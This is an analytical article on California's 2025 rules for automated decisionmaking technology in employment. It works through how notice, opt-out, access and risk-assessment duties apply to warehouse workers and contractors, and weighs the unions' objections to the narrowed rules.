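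All five board members voted to adopt the rules on July 24, according to the meeting transcript (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). They included Mactaggart, who had voted against opening the rulemaking in November, and Urban, who had thought the May draft gave business more than the board intended.

In its official reasons, the agency said that the new definition of ADMT focused on a higher-risk use of the technology, namely use without any human involvement. It wanted to bring California closer to other jurisdictions and reduce the number of technologies that businesses had to consider. It gave similar reasons for shortening the list of significant decisions. The agency described both cuts as a way to simplify compliance "at this time" and reserved the right to revisit each definition in future rules.

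## What do the final rules give workers, and how did the unions respond?

Under the adopted rules, a worker's rights depend mostly on how her manager uses the software's output. For example, a warehouse employee who is dismissed because productivity software gave her a low score has a right to notice, an explanation and either an opt-out or an appeal, but only if nobody properly reviewed the score. In June 2025 the unions' coalition told the agency that this condition effectively excluded workers from the rules on automated decisions.

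### One warehouse, three cases

The duties come from the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026). Businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisionmaking technology, so the example assumes that a company covered by the act dismisses the worker after that date. The third case involves a contractor who receives jobs from the same company's software.

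| Duty | Manager merely accepts the employee's score | Manager reviews the score properly | Software assigns jobs to a contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-use notice | Yes | No | No |
| Opt-out | Yes, unless the employer offers a human appeal | No | No |
| Access to an explanation | Yes | No | No |
| Risk assessment | Yes | Yes, if the software infers her performance from systematic observation | Yes, if the software draws similar inferences about the contractor |

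In the first case, the rules still cover the software even though the manager signed. A reviewer has to analyze the score and any other relevant information, and this manager analyzed neither.

The employer therefore owed the employee a pre-use notice that named the specific decision, such as choosing whom to dismiss. It also had to explain what data the software used, what it produced, what part a manager played and how the company would decide about people who opted out. She may have read this information long before her dismissal, because employers can include it in the notice they give when they first collect a worker's data. One notice can also cover several uses. The rules give the example of productivity software that allocates work, sets pay and picks employees for demotion.

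She could have opted out at any time before the dismissal. The employer would then have had 15 business days to stop using the software on her, and could not have retaliated. Two exceptions let employers refuse an opt-out, one for hiring and one for assigning work and setting pay, but neither covers dismissal. A commenter on the May 2025 draft asked the agency to extend the hiring exception to every employment decision. The agency refused in its published replies (CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*). It thought a business was unlikely to dismiss so many people in one day that an opt-out would be unworkable.

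The employer can therefore refuse the opt-out only by offering an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The reviewer must understand the score and consider any evidence the employee sends in. But the appeal provisions don't require the employer to keep paying her during the appeal or to give written reasons, and opting out after the dismissal would not reverse it.

The access right lets a dismissed worker ask how the software processed her information and how the employer used the result. If the employer used the tool on her more than four times in a year, the employer can summarize the year's scores and the factors that affected them on average. Productivity software could easily pass that threshold in a week. The employer must still explain how it used the output in the dismissal, but it can leave out trade secrets.

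In the second case, the manager checks whether a broken conveyor or an injury explains the low score, and has the authority to keep the employee on. The software then no longer counts as ADMT, so the notice, opt-out and access rights no longer apply. The employee could still use the act's general right to obtain her personal information. One business commenter said that this right already covers the inputs and outputs of automated tools when they contain personal information. If so, she might get the score, but not an explanation of it.

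The employer must still complete a risk assessment because a separate provision covers software that infers a worker's performance, behavior or location from systematic observation, whether or not a manager reviews the results. For monitoring that began before 2026, though, the deadline is December 31, 2027, so the employer could dismiss the worker months before the assessment is due.

The definition of a significant decision covers the allocation or assignment of work only "for employees", so a company can use software to decide which contractor gets a job without triggering any of the ADMT duties. Decisions about a contractor's pay, suspension or termination still count as significant. If an app sets the price of each job, the contractor should get notice and access rights, but the exception for pay may let the company refuse a request to opt out.

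Some commenters had wanted the rules to exclude more. One argued that Uber, DoorDash and Instacart assign tasks by algorithm in the normal course of business, and that these assignments are not significant decisions. The agency kept the rule for employees and said it had left out contractors to simplify implementation. The distinction between employees and contractors is hard to defend when a driver depends on an app, because being assigned too few good jobs can cost the driver as much as a pay cut.

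### Does any human involvement defeat the rules?

The coalition responded to the May draft in a letter dated June 2, 2025. The Federation signed it, along with 40 other organizations and 11 individuals. The agency doesn't name commenters in its replies, but several of the comments it summarizes closely follow the letter's wording.

The signers' main objection was that even a "modicum" of human involvement would take a tool out of scope. This misreads the text. A manager who glances at a score and signs the form doesn't meet the conditions, and neither does one who studies the score carefully but has no power to change the outcome. Other commenters asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources. The agency replied that analyzing the output already includes "devoting the necessary time and resources". If it enforces that reading, a manager's approval of hundreds of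 dismissals in an afternoon won't count as human involvement.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's official reasons for the regulation use the looser phrase "without any human involvement". An employer could still quote that phrase to support the coalition's pessimistic reading, but the conditions in the regulation should prevail.

The coalition had already raised a stronger, practical objection in January, that employers judge for themselves whether the rules apply to them. The agency answered that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage", because wrongly treating a tool as exempt would break the law. That is true, but it doesn't explain how anyone would discover the violation. The ADMT provisions don't require employers to keep a record of how managers reviewed each score, and a manager who agreed with the software every time might still have reviewed every case properly.

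The agency can investigate in response to an anonymous complaint or a referral from a private organization, so a supervisor could report that managers approve whatever the software recommends, and a union could pass on the evidence. Someone inside the company would still have to notice the problem and report it.

Even the agency could not always say whether the rules covered a particular use of AI. One commenter asked about a fuel delivery company that used AI to monitor truck drivers' routes, stops and behavior and flagged some drivers for a supervisor to review. The agency replied that coverage would depend on the specific facts. That is a reasonable answer to a short question, but a driver would seldom know those facts.

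The signers also argued that because the statute counts profiling at work as ADMT, the rules should cover software that scores workers even when a manager makes the final decision. This legal objection deserves more attention than the "modicum" claim. The agency replied that the law let it focus on higher-risk uses, and that workplace evaluations remain covered when they replace human decisions. Its authority to fill gaps in the statute supports that answer, but the voters included profiling by name, and the adopted rules give no ADMT rights over much of it.

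The coalition also argued, less convincingly, that the ADMT rules would protect fewer than 10% of the workers at firms under the act. The agency had estimated that the rules would reach only a tenth of those firms, and the signers reasoned that not everyone at a firm is subject to its software. But large employers are probably more likely to use such tools, so a tenth of the firms could employ far more than a tenth of the workers.

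### The other objections

The signers were right that contractors had lost protection over job assignments, but they went too far in citing "robo-firings" by gig platforms, because termination by software without human involvement is still a significant decision for contractors. They also wrote that the ADMT rules no longer covered biometric tools used to make significant decisions. The agency had deleted extra requirements for these tools, but the tools still count as ADMT if they replace human judgment. The adopted text gives the example of an employer that uses emotion recognition on videotaped interviews to decide whom to hire.

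The loss of the use notice is more serious. The coalition gave the example of a fast food worker who would not know that an algorithm had fired her, and so would not know to ask for an explanation. The agency replied that it had removed the notice to simplify implementation and that workers would still get the pre-use notice. But a worker learns from the pre-use notice only that her employer may use software to dismiss people, and she may receive it years before she is fired. The use notice would have informed her that her employer had just used the software to dismiss her.

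The signers added that the employer no longer had to disclose the actual output, such as the worker's score. The text partly supports them, because the explanation must let the worker understand how the software produced a result about her but only "may include" the specific output. An employer could try to meet that standard without disclosing the score, though it's hard to see how a worker could check a decision based on a score she hasn't seen. The coalition called the access right "a hollow promise", which is too strong, because the employer must still explain the logic and how it used the result.

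The coalition objected that, under the opt-out rules, an employer could declare that it used a tool only to assign work or set pay, and that the tool did not discriminate, without doing the evaluation that the November proposal had required. The agency replied that "a business must actually comply", not just declare that it does.

The new test is stricter in one respect, because a tool that unlawfully discriminates fails it even if the employer evaluated the tool carefully. But without a required evaluation, a worker or regulator has less evidence. The word "solely" in the exceptions may matter more. Businesses asked the agency to delete it, and the agency refused. A warehouse that uses the same software to assign tasks and to choose whom to dismiss therefore appears unable to claim the exception for assigning work.

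### What remains of the risk assessment

The coalition thought the cuts in the May draft had made risk assessments weak, and that perhaps the most important cut was the removal of the ban on processing.

The adopted text supports this objection more than the signers mentioned. An employer must identify its system's benefits and its harms to privacy, but the definition of a "risk assessment report" leaves out both. The report covers the purpose, the data, the safeguards and the decision to go ahead, among other things. If the agency demands the report on the warehouse's software, it will learn what safeguards the company chose, but not necessarily which harms it expected. The agency would have to ask further questions to judge whether the company had weighed the benefits and harms honestly.

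The routine filings contain even less information. By April 1, 2028, businesses must tell the agency how many assessments they carried out in 2026 and 2027 and which categories of information these involved. An executive must also attest under penalty of perjury that the business carried out the assessments. One commenter warned that enforcement would be limited without public access to the assessments. The agency replied that it had the power to enforce the requirement.

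Employers may consult the people whose data they plan to use, or groups that represent them, but don't have to. They must involve staff whose jobs include handling the data, so a warehouse might have to include the analyst who sets up its monitoring but not the workers being monitored.

Unions may find the requirement to update assessments useful. An employer must review each assessment at least every three years, but must update it within 45 days if a material change creates new harms or makes existing ones worse. Under the rules, numerous complaints about the risks may count as such a change. A union could collect complaints from warehouse staff about constant tracking and argue that the employer had to update its assessment. The employer could disagree, and it would not have to show the union the updated assessment.

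### Did the agency adopt nothing from January?

The signers were right in substance that the final rules included none of their January recommendations. The adopted text omits the broad definition, mandatory consultation, comparison figures for workers and the power to order an employer to stop.

The agency removed two of the opt-out exceptions the unions had criticized, one for workplace profiling and one for security, but only because it had narrowed the rules so much that it no longer considered the exceptions necessary. Their removal helped workers little, because the right to opt out no longer applied to most workplace profiling.

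The rules also forbid employers from describing the purpose of their processing in generic terms such as "to improve our services". This resembles another request in the January letter, but the ban probably predates the letter, because the agency's list of changes mentions only added examples on this point.

Unions made one small gain outside the list of recommendations. The May draft introduced a category of "sensitive locations" that includes union offices. An employer that uses software to infer a worker's interests or behavior from her presence at a union office must carry out a risk assessment. The rules also state that union membership and interest in unionizing are not part of "performance at work". Neither provision bans such monitoring, but they would make it harder for an employer to present tracking organizers as ordinary performance management.

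After the June comments, the agency slightly changed the definition of ADMT because businesses worried that the rules might treat all profiling as ADMT. The new definition includes profiling only when it replaces human decisions. The agency regarded this as a clarification, and it made no comparable change for the coalition.

### The Legislature and the agency in 2026

Business commenters had urged the agency to leave automated decisions at work to others, pointing to pending bills that included SB 7, Senator Jerry McNerney's bill on automated decisions in employment. The agency replied that the commenters had not identified any actual conflict with existing law. Governor Newsom then vetoed SB 7 in 2025, so it did not become law alongside the agency's narrowed rules.

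Its successor, SB 947, became law on September 30, 2026 and takes effect on July 1, 2027, six months after businesses must comply with the ADMT rules. A warehouse employee dismissed in the spring of 2027 will therefore be covered by the agency's rules but not by the new statute.

In April 2026 the agency invited comments on employee data, and CalChamber asked it not to write new rules. In July the agency began an audit of gig platforms. The audit started too early to test compliance with the ADMT duties. But contractors have had the act's general privacy rights since 2023, and a platform that introduced new monitoring of its drivers in 2026 may already have needed to do a risk assessment first.
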